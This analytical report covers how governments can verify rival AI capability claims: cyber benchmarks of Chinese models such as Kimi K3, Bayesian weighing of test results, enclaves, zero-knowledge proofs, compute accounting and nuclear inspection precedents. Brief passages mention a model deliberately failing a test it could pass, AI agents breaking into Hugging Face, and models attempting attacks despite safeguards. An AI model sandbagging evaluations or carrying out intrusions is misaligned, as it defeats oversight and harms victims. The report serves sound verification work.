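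Even within hacking, the type of task matters. GLM-5.2 did relatively worse on UK AISI's simulated network, which requires a long chain of steps, than on its short tasks, which each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests, and cannot tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or long-term planning. UK AISI also says that its setup probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

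CAISI's and Epoch AI's estimates differ for another reason. *How far behind are open models* sorted about 110 comparisons from 17 benchmarks by whether the questions were private. Open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten on private ones. Epoch AI's figure is near the first range and CAISI's is near the second, but almost all the data came from Epoch AI's collection of benchmark scores, so the analysis is not fully independent of Epoch AI. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores.

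The American lead measured with private questions may be somewhat overstated. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and *How far behind are open models* notes that faulty hosting can lower a model's scores. It adds that some American developers may have had access to private questions, which would make American models look further ahead. CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own, which avoided the hosting problem.

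Testers also define catching up differently. Epoch AI counts an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed model is significantly better, so uncertainty about the scores shortens the estimated lag. If Epoch AI instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the estimated lag would rise from four months to six.

All these figures describe past progress. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on the Artificial Analysis index. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 when the best closed model scored 60, and the 3.4-month figure does not show how long Chinese developers will need to reach 60. UK AISI likewise cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the sharp jumps in hacking skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

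The 3% gap that Chinese state media reported in October comes from two scores on the LiveBench benchmark, 81.1 for DeepSeek's best model and 83.4 for Anthropic's, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Only three of LiveBench's top fifteen models were Chinese. Near the top of a scale, a small difference in score can reflect a large difference in ability. In CAISI's table, V4 Pro is three points behind GPT-5.5 on two of the mathematics tests but 39 points behind on the hacking challenges.

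A Chinese model came first in one test on new material. In November an Israeli company, A Security, built web applications that no model could have trained on, planted 14 flaws in each, and set seven models to find them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each averaged 86%, and the other closed models, from OpenAI, xAI and Google, did worse. But DeepSeek's lead was only one flaw, 13 of 14 against 12, and the test included no Anthropic model. Finding flaws in web applications is also a different task from turning a known flaw into a working attack on a browser.

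Self-interest has more influence on which of these true results a government or company puts first. DeepSeek publicised benchmarks on which V4 Pro looked level, while CAISI's headline result used a combination of benchmarks on which it looked behind. Emphasis also differs within the US government. Unlike CAISI, the House Homeland Security Committee stresses how close the Chinese models are, saying that "near-frontier performance" is driving companies to adopt them. The committee wants Washington to build an American alternative to Chinese open models.

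### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. Its first test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and scores points for each stage of an attack it can build.

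The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. The last stage, arbitrary code execution, lets an attacker run any program on the target. The American models reached this stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did not reach it on any.

The second test was "The Last Ones", the simulated company network that UK AISI had used before. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5. TechInformed notes that the later steps take longer and need more specialist skill, so the step counts understate the difference.

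Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models had managed six and seven. One success shows that the model can complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to show reliably how often it would. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from below 1% to about 45%, which overlaps with the interval for a model that succeeds six times in ten, starting at about 26%. The network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if somebody directs it and gives it initial access.

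The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, such as filters that block hacking requests, to measure their maximum capability. Kimi K3 kept its safeguards, but they didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The comparison is therefore a reasonable measure of maximum capability, but it exaggerates the gap between what the public could do with each model. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, the institutes also ran only a selection of tests on it and based its overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone. Outsiders can't easily repeat the comparison because the report does not say which American models make up the 76.2% average, as Shen (2026) points out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

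Kimi K3's low hacking score may not mean that it is equally weak in other areas. Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training the model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests that this could explain weak hacking alongside stronger results elsewhere, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking answers and a model trained on the remaining outputs would not learn from them. The accusation is unproven, and a company that cared more about selling office software would produce the same pattern.

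### What a negative result is worth

Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50% chance that China has a model with a certain dangerous capability. It runs a test that detects the capability 80% of the time if the model has it, and gives a false alarm 5% of the time if it doesn't. The test comes back negative. If the capability would certainly be present in the model that Washington tested, the chance that China has it falls to

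(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

But Chinese developers may hold the capability only in a model that they haven't released. Suppose that such capabilities appear in released models just 30% of the time. If China has the capability, the test is now negative with probability 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.95, or 0.725, and the answer becomes

(0.5 × 0.725) / (0.5 × 0.725 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 43%

The result that earlier removed most of the worry now hardly changes it, and the table shows that better testing does not help much either.

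| Result | Belief if the capability would be in a released model | Belief if there is a 30% chance that it would be |
|---|---|---|
| One negative test | 17% | 43% |
| Two independent negative tests | 4% | 42% |
| A negative result from a perfect test | 0% | 41% |
| One positive test | 94% | 85% |

A positive result remains strong evidence in both columns. Tests of published models can therefore show that a state has understated what those models can do, but they can't reassure a rival that fears the state has a secret model. That would require checks on unreleased models, which need the state's cooperation.

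Nobody knows the true share for China. It partly depends on whether Beijing wants to hide a capability, because it would then keep that capability out of the models Chinese companies publish. If Washington were sure that Beijing would do this, a negative test would leave Washington's estimate at 50%.

Negative results also go out of date. In July, Kimi K3 failed to achieve code execution in Chrome's engine. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. The model, browser and setup were different, so this doesn't contradict the July test. But an official who relied on that test in November to judge Chinese open models would have had a badly outdated view of them.

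### Biased sources and neutral testers

A third country that wants to know how good V4 Pro is can listen to both DeepSeek and CAISI. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) extends Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk to two biased experts who both know the truth and speak in turn. Hearing both is never better than hearing only the less biased one if they want to mislead the listener in the same direction, but it always helps if they want to mislead in opposite directions. In the second case, letting the first expert reply to the second can reveal the whole truth.

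DeepSeek wants V4 Pro to look strong, while CAISI's political superiors want it to look weak. DeepSeek's figures imply a lag of about two months and CAISI's imply eight, so if each errs only in its own favour, the true lag is between the two. Where they agree, as they broadly do on mathematics, the third country can be fairly confident. Agreement between DeepSeek and the House committee would be much weaker evidence, because both have reasons to describe Chinese models as close to the frontier. DeepSeek wants to attract customers, and the committee wants to win support for its programme.

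Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, considered sources that know about more than one thing. Suppose DeepSeek exaggerates its model's coding skill to win customers but has nothing to gain from misstating its hacking skill, while a foreign security agency exaggerates the hacking skill to get a bigger budget but doesn't care about the coding. The listener can learn both facts exactly by asking each source about the subject on which it has no reason to lie. Battaglini proved that something similar is usually possible even when each source has a stake in both subjects, however large its bias, as long as the two don't want to mislead in the same direction. The listener has to combine the reports so that each source can shift the conclusion only in a way it doesn't care about.

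Both results assume that the sources know the truth perfectly, and Battaglini's also requires that they don't collude and that the listener understands their biases. Real testers make mistakes and have mixed motives. But tests of an open-weight model are better than cheap talk, because the listener can rerun some of them.

A neutral tester would be more useful to governments that distrust both sides. In the earlier example, a negative result lowers belief from 50% to 17%. If a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that the tester would report a negative result whatever it found, the same report lowers belief only to about 31%. A tester that everyone trusted would bring the figure back to 17% with the same test.

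Britain's part in the Kimi K3 assessment makes the testing somewhat more independent, since the size of the American lead matters less to Britain than to the United States. But Britain is an American ally, and the two institutes ran the same tests together. A second tester adds most when its mistakes are independent of the first tester's. In the example, two independent negative tests lower the probability that the model has the capability to 4%, whereas repeating the same tasks with the same setup could leave it near 17%.

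In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) argues that several members of the international network of AI safety institutes should scrutinise some results, because a network that avoids all duplication could rely on one flawed method. She thinks members can safely share evaluation standards and definitions of an AI incident, but she is more cautious about detailed test methods, which could help an attacker if they leaked. Companies might also stop cooperating with an institute that passed on their secrets. This risk is small for published models, because the tester needs nothing from the developer.

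A multinational tester could set the scoring and computing budget in advance, run every model the same way, and use secret tasks contributed by both the US and Chinese governments. Neither government could then choose only the tests on which its own companies do well. American developers would still have to decide whether to supply versions of their models without safeguards. If they didn't, the tester would underestimate what those models can do.

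### Incidents as evidence

A state can sometimes learn what a rival's models can do without anyone having planned a test. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave Beijing information about OpenAI's agents that no American official had reported to it. Until then, the public evidence on long attacks had come largely from simulations like "The Last Ones", which have no defenders, whereas Hugging Face was a real company whose staff fought back.

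Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a freely available Chinese model, to help defend itself during the incident, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. An American official reading about the incident could also learn that the model was good enough for emergency security work.

An incident is hard to fake, and the victim has its own records, which the reporting state doesn't control. But like a demonstration, an incident sets only a lower bound on capability. It also lacks the controls of a test, so outsiders don't know how many times the agents had failed elsewhere, how much computing power they used or how good the defences were. First accounts can be wrong too. In the week the news broke, The Decoder wrote that Hugging Face had fended off an attempted hack by OpenAI's models, but later reports said hundreds of agents had got in.

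The absence of incidents is very weak evidence that a state lacks such agents. Suppose that a state with them has a 10% chance each year of a public incident that reveals them, and that a state without them has a 1% chance of being wrongly blamed for one. If the rival initially puts the probability that the state has the agents at 50%, an incident raises it to about 91%, but a year without one lowers it only to about 48%. The drop would be smaller still for a country where companies and officials can keep a break-in out of the news.

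## Verifying a test result and the absence of a stronger model

A state that wants to check a rival's report about an unreleased model needs the rival's help, because outside testers can't access the model. Suppose Beijing reports that China's most capable model, which its developer has not released, solved 83% of an agreed set of hacking tasks. Washington would need to check four claims: that the tested model is the one Beijing named, that the testers ran the agreed test unaltered, that the model scored 83%, and that no Chinese developer has a stronger model.

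If China reports to Washington that its best model scored 83% on a capability test, the report is misleading if it misstates the model, the test or the score, or if China has a stronger model. A genuine 83% from China's second-best model would still give Washington the wrong idea of Chinese capability. Cryptography and specialised chips can help to check the model, the test and the score. To check that no stronger model exists, Washington would need an account of China's computing power.

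### Committing to a model

A state can commit to a model without showing it to anyone. The developer runs the model's weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, and gives the string to the rival. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same string or to recover the weights from the string. If the testing equipment later computes the same string, the rival knows the equipment holds the same model.

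The rival should receive a hash of the model's weights before the testers choose their questions, so that the developer can't train the model on those questions or swap in a different model. The developer should also commit to the harness and settings, since these alone can change a score greatly, as they did for GPT-6 Astra. If the developer publishes the weights a year later, the rival can check them against the hash, rerun the test and find out whether the original report was true.

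Committing to a model with a hash requires almost no trust, but a state that wants to look weak can provide a genuine hash of a weak model.

An ordinary hash takes very little compute. Mathematical proofs about what a model computes need a more elaborate commitment that takes longer to make. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a method for proving how a developer trained a model, reports commitment times of 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters for models of up to 13 billion parameters. At that rate, committing to a trillion-parameter model would take about a day and a half, which is tolerable because a developer does it only once per version.

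### Testing inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer chip that encrypts the data it works on, so even the machine's owner can't read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how two parties can use one to run a test without showing each other their secrets.

The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip. The chip uses it to sign an attestation, a statement containing the hashes of the software it has loaded. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's published certificates. Both parties request an attestation and compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed to use. Each request includes a new random number, so nobody can answer it with an old attestation.

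The developer then uploads the encrypted weights and the code that runs the model, while the tester uploads the encrypted questions and scoring code. Each side reviews the other's code. Either side may black out parts of its own code, and a software tool confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations, which cannot send data out of the enclave. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to the side or sides they agreed should see it. This process keeps the weights secret from the tester and the questions secret from the developer.

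*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) adds a public log. Its enclave signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and publishes the statement in the log. A foreign government could check the log without having taken part in the test. If both governments counted only logged runs, a state couldn't run a test twenty times and report only the lowest score.

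In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first such test of a company's secret model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested the model with questions that no model had processed before, from a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions covered subjects such as cyberattacks, violent crime and weapons of mass destruction. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test on content that would be harmful in Singapore.

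Both tests used PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* contrasts the new evaluation with a 2024 trial of the method, in which Anthropic and UK AISI used GPT-2, an old public model, and a public dataset, so neither had any real secrets at stake.

The test ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip and used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model from 2025, although Google calls it "frontier class". The largest models need many chips working together, which Trask and colleagues leave for future work. They also report that AVERI could not inspect all of the code, because rebuilding the model from open-source parts would have taken Google too much engineering work. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI accepted this, but Beijing would be unlikely to accept it from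 an American company.

CAISI is also studying how to test AI systems when the model, the data or the questions must stay confidential, including for national security reasons. According to NIST's *Announcement* (2026), it signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March for this work, and the results are to inform voluntary standards. The announcement names no frontier model to be tested and does not mention tests between rival governments.

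Enclaves on modern AI chips should add little computing to a test. Trask and colleagues cite an Nvidia estimate of less than 5%, although they did not measure it in the pilot, and they found that contracts and code review were the main obstacles. Older technology costs far more. Schnabl and colleagues used an enclave that did not support AI chips, so they ran a compressed model with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors. They paid $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), compared with $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave and $0.12 on an AI chip. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, while the uncompressed one scored 58.9%.

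Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. If the secret keys leaked, or the manufacturer helped one side, a state could forge an attestation. The Google pilot used Intel and Nvidia hardware, and Beijing might suspect that US intelligence had those companies' keys. Washington would have the same worry about a Chinese chip.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several manufacturers. If an American chip and a Chinese chip both attested to a score of 83%, a forger would need help from both manufacturers. But the weights and questions would then sit inside both chips, and a flaw in either could expose them. Rival governments would have to weigh this risk against the added protection from forgery. The governments might also put the machines in a third country, because whoever owns the building has more opportunity to attack the hardware.

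### Proving a score mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Such a proof could show that the model with a given hash gave specific answers to specific questions, without the verifier having to trust any chip.

To make a cryptographic proof of a test result, the developer runs the model and records the intermediate results, which can amount to hundreds of billions of numbers for a long text. Software expresses the rules of the computation as equations that these numbers must satisfy, then combines the equations into polynomials. The verifier checks whether the polynomials match at a randomly chosen point instead of checking every equation. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points, so if the verifier picks from two billion values, a false record has at most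 a 0.05% chance of passing. Real systems pick from far larger sets, which makes the chance negligible.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) bundled proofs of individual answers into a proof of a benchmark score, but only for small and medium-sized models. Later systems handle much larger ones. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) used one graphics chip to prove the output of models with about 32 billion parameters. For one of them, a proof covering 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents. Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Proving a test of 1,000 questions of that length would cost about $64. It would take about 18 hours if the developer proved them in groups of four. The verifier can check each proof in less than a minute on an ordinary processor core.

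Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, however. Each leaks a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely. A state that used Sable for a secret model would reveal its weights after about nineteen tests of 1,000 questions, so Sable is better suited to open-weight models.

Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg compares with Sable, keeps the model's weights hidden. It produced proofs for outputs of Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model that uses about 16 billion of its roughly 400 billion parameters for each token. But FlashProve handled only 1,024 tokens at a time, and by default each proof confirms only one token of the model's answer.

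Both systems also prove the output of a modified model. AI chips normally use approximate decimal arithmetic, and the results can vary slightly with how the software groups the calculations. A proof needs exact whole numbers, so the developer has to convert the model first. On ordinary text, one converted model's most likely next token matched the original's 86% of the time. Two others scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. Conversion is accurate enough for many reports, but the two sides would have to agree that the score belongs to the converted version.

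Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, considers this mismatch a fundamental weakness, because customers don't use the converted model. Song's system checks random samples of the original computation instead. With its default settings, though, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the answer's tokens, and still pass. Cutting this tolerance from 50% to 10% makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much work. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) also uses spot checks, which reduce proving time from minutes to milliseconds on a model with 7 billion parameters but give a weaker guarantee.

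| System | Whom or what the verifier must trust | Model tested | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits | The enclave's maker, Amazon | 8 billion parameters, compressed | About 48 times the price of an AI chip without an enclave |
| Double Blind Evals | Intel, Nvidia and Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Under 5% extra computing, by Nvidia's estimate |
| Sable | Cryptography and the verifier's software | About 32 billion parameters | 41 to 50 times as long as running the model |
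| FlashProve | Cryptography and the verifier's software | About 400 billion parameters | 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary system takes to read the text, according to Song |
| FlashProve-Next | Cryptography, the verifier's software and a tolerance for errors | 0.6 billion parameters | 450 seconds per proof |

Another disadvantage of mathematical proofs compared with enclaves is that the developer has to see the questions to prove the answers, so the tester can't keep them secret for the next model. Committing to the current model before seeing the questions does at least stop the developer from training that model on them.

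Proofs also suit short questions better than the long tasks that matter most for hacking. The longest text in Sable's tests had 16,384 tokens, and an agent that works for hours can produce many times more. A proof about the model also does not cover how the simulated network responds to the agent's commands, which affects the agent's score. The two sides could run the network inside an enclave, but they would then have to trust a chip manufacturer again.

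Neither method shows that the developer tried to get the model's best performance. A model can fail a test it is able to pass, so a state that trained its model to fail could supply an authentic proof of a misleading score. An agreement could let the rival's testers choose the prompts and retrain the model inside the enclave, but the 2026 pilot didn't do this.

### Accounting for computing power

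A rival can't test a model it doesn't know exists, but it can look for the resources that a stronger model would have needed. Training one takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity over weeks or months. If the rival knew how many chips a state had, where they were and what they had been used for, it could tell whether the state had enough spare computing power for a secret programme. It would need much the same information to enforce a cap on computing power, which an honest state might offer as a costly signal.

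The account would begin with a chip inventory. The state would declare how many AI chips it had made, bought, sold and scrapped, and the rival would compare the total with manufacturers' records and its own estimates. Even a small error in the total could hide enough chips to train a dangerous model. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and training typically uses perhaps 40% of that. If training a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ calculations, about ten times what the most powerful models used in 2024, about 29,000 H100s could finish the job in 100 days. If a country declared a million such chips and the rival could confirm the total only to within 3%, the rival could fail to notice that 30,000 were missing.

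*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) contains an early list of ten ways to check such an account, grouped by how much cooperation they require.

A state can use five of the methods without the other's permission. Satellites can photograph cooling equipment and detect the heat from chips. Estimates of a site's electricity use indicate roughly how many calculations it performs. Customs records and financial transactions can show who is buying chips, and insiders may report what they know.

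Three more methods require inspectors to have access to data centres, chip factories and AI developers. At a developer's offices, inspectors might interview staff and examine the records of a training run. The last two methods require changes to the chips so that they report their location or send an alert when used for a forbidden purpose.

All of these methods have limits. The 29,000 chips in the example would draw about 40 megawatts, enough for a power company or an analyst with satellite images to notice if they were all in one building. They would be harder to spot if they were spread across many small sites, or in a country that already has thousands of megawatts of legitimate data centres. Wasil and colleagues warn that rough measurements of energy use may reveal only large violations. Customs records are of little use for tracking chips that a country makes for itself.

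Whistleblowers can reveal what satellites miss, as Vladimir Pasechnik did when he exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying them, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission did when it awarded $83 million to three people who reported misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch. American law protected those three, but an engineer who reported a secret government programme to a foreign power might face prison or worse. Wasil and colleagues therefore also propose regular in-person interviews with staff, which would let people speak without having to seek out an inspector.

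Several weak methods can be effective together. If three independent methods each had a 40% chance of finding a hidden programme within a year, the chance that at least one would find it would be 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. A rival that saw a 50% chance of such a programme would lower its estimate to about 18% if all three found nothing that year, assuming that they never raise false alarms. In the earlier example, a negative test of a published model lowered the same estimate only to 43%. In practice, the methods are not fully independent, because a government careful enough to hide a building from satellites will probably hide the purchases too.

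A state could also use declared chips for undeclared work, so a complete inventory would not be enough. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips occasionally save a record of the weights they are training, which inspectors can compare with the developer's account of the run. A small sample could be enough. If a secret project used 3% of a country's declared chips, a random sample of 100 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) of including at least one. Random sampling cannot find chips that the state never declared, and it fails if the state can alter the records. Proofs of training such as *zkLLMPoT* could eventually show that declared chips had trained the declared model, but they have reached only 13 billion parameters, which is still far from frontier scale.

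*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, combines these methods in more detail. It concludes that states could eventually rely on six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three use methods that depend on people, such as whistleblower programmes. The report cautions that many of the technologies still need to be built or tested against a determined opponent.

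Another 2025 report, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of more dangerous AI. Its draft treaty would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. Such a low limit would leave less room for a hidden project, but inspectors would have to track many more sites, including some at universities and ordinary companies.

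Even a perfect account of computing power would set only a rough limit on capability. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given skill every year, hidden chips with a tenth of the power needed today would be enough in a little over three years. A state might also improve a published model, which takes far less computing power than training a new one, or steal a rival's weights, which takes hardly any. An inspector who had accounted for every chip could therefore rule out a very large secret training run, but not the existence of a stronger model.

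### When checks expose too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why states seldom agree to such thorough checks. An arms agreement needs enough monitoring to reveal cheating, but the same monitoring can show a rival how to attack. If any monitoring thorough enough to reassure the rival is too dangerous for the inspected state, the two will keep arming even though both would prefer an agreement.

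One case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where United Nations inspectors searched for banned weapons. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. The United States and Britain had bombed Iraq weeks earlier. Iraq was hiding things from the inspectors, but it had reason to fear them even where it had nothing illegal to hide.

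Suppose a state has ten large data centres, one of which may contain a secret model. Its rival will sign an agreement only if inspectors have at least a 60% chance of finding the model, which means visiting six sites. Each visit also shows the rival where the power lines and cooling systems are, and the state is willing to reveal this about no more than four sites, so they cannot reach an agreement. If another kind of check were just as reliable as a visit but revealed only a third as much, the state could accept up to twelve, enough to cover all ten sites.

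AI seems to offer narrower checks of this kind. An enclave can release a score without revealing the weights, whereas an inspector confirming how a missile works may have to see parts of its design. Inspectors could count chips by serial number without learning what they compute, and compare hashes of training records without reading the data. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verifying a ban on superintelligence projects. They argue that such a project would look very different from civilian AI and would not be part of the wider economy, and that verification has historically succeeded under these conditions.

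Their argument is weaker for the models that governments would report on today. Companies use the same frontier models to write software, answer customers and find security flaws, and the chips that train a model can serve customers the next day. An inspector at a busy data centre would have to learn a lot about the work there to tell whether any of it was secret. Much of a developer's advantage also lies in its training methods, which could leak through an interview or a training record, and stolen model weights are easier to carry away than a missile.

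Narrow checks are much more useful for verifying a test score than for verifying that no stronger model exists. A score concerns one model that the state chose to submit. To rule out a hidden stronger model, inspectors may need access to any building with enough electricity, including military bases and intelligence agencies, where a government has the most to lose by admitting them. A device that reported only how much computing took place there would reveal less than a visit, but the rival would still have to trust that the state had not tampered with it.

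### Two nuclear declarations

In the early 1990s, North Korea and South Africa both declared their nuclear materials to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had to decide whether each declaration was complete.

In May 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in 1990, in a single operation on damaged fuel rods. Inspectors took samples from its equipment and waste. The samples contained plutonium-241, which slowly decays into americium-241. Separating plutonium removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the separation took place. About 5% of the plutonium-241 decays within one year, 9% within two and 14% within three. The samples pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, and the plutonium in the waste did not match the plutonium North Korea had declared.

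The analysis showed that the declaration was false but not how much plutonium was missing. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, said it could be grams or kilograms. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two sites it suspected of holding undeclared waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

South Africa joined the treaty in July 1991 and declared its highly enriched uranium that October. It did not say that some of the uranium had come from six nuclear bombs it had secretly built and then dismantled. President F. W. de Klerk revealed this in March 1993. *Nuclear Verification in South Africa* (1995), by the IAEA officials Adolf von Baeckmann, Gary Dillon and Demetrius Perricos, describes how the agency checked the declaration. Inspectors calculated how much enriched uranium the country's pilot plant could have made and at first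 found an apparent discrepancy. After South Africa gave them years of operating records and access to former staff, they concluded that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced.

Inspectors also visited the former weapons factory and the shafts in the Kalahari Desert that South Africa had dug for nuclear tests. In September 1993, after almost two years of work, the IAEA reported that it had found no indication that the declaration was incomplete. Even with this much access, it did not claim to have proved that the declaration was complete.

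Coe and Vaynman's argument helps explain why only South Africa opened its sites. South Africa wanted the world to believe it had given up its bombs, and because it had, inspectors could expose little that it still needed to protect, whereas North Korea still had a programme to hide. A state with a leading AI industry would find openness harder than South Africa did, because it would want to keep its models even if it had declared them all.

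AI chips also have no equivalent of americium, which inspectors can use to estimate when plutonium was separated. A chip used to train a secret model last year looks the same as one used to serve customers, unless it kept records that its owner could not alter. Electricity bills and purchase orders provide some history, but the reporting state may control them. Inspectors who arrived in 2030 might therefore have no reliable way to reconstruct what a data centre did in 2027. Governments that may want to verify declarations later need to start keeping tamper-resistant records well before they sign an agreement.

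The table shows the best available check for each of the four claims and how ready it was in November 2026.

| Claim | Best available check | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| This is the named model | A hash of the weights, harness and settings, sent before the test | Ready for models of any size |
| The testers ran the agreed test unaltered | An enclave that attests to the software and keeps the questions secret | Piloted on one small commercial model, but not across many chips or between rival states |
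| The model got this score | A score signed by an enclave, or a zero-knowledge proof | Enclaves as above; proofs work for short texts but not for long agent tasks |
| No stronger model exists | A chip inventory, checked with inspections, satellites, energy data and whistleblowers | Monitoring from outside can find large sites now; inspections need an agreement, and chips that report on their own use need more development |
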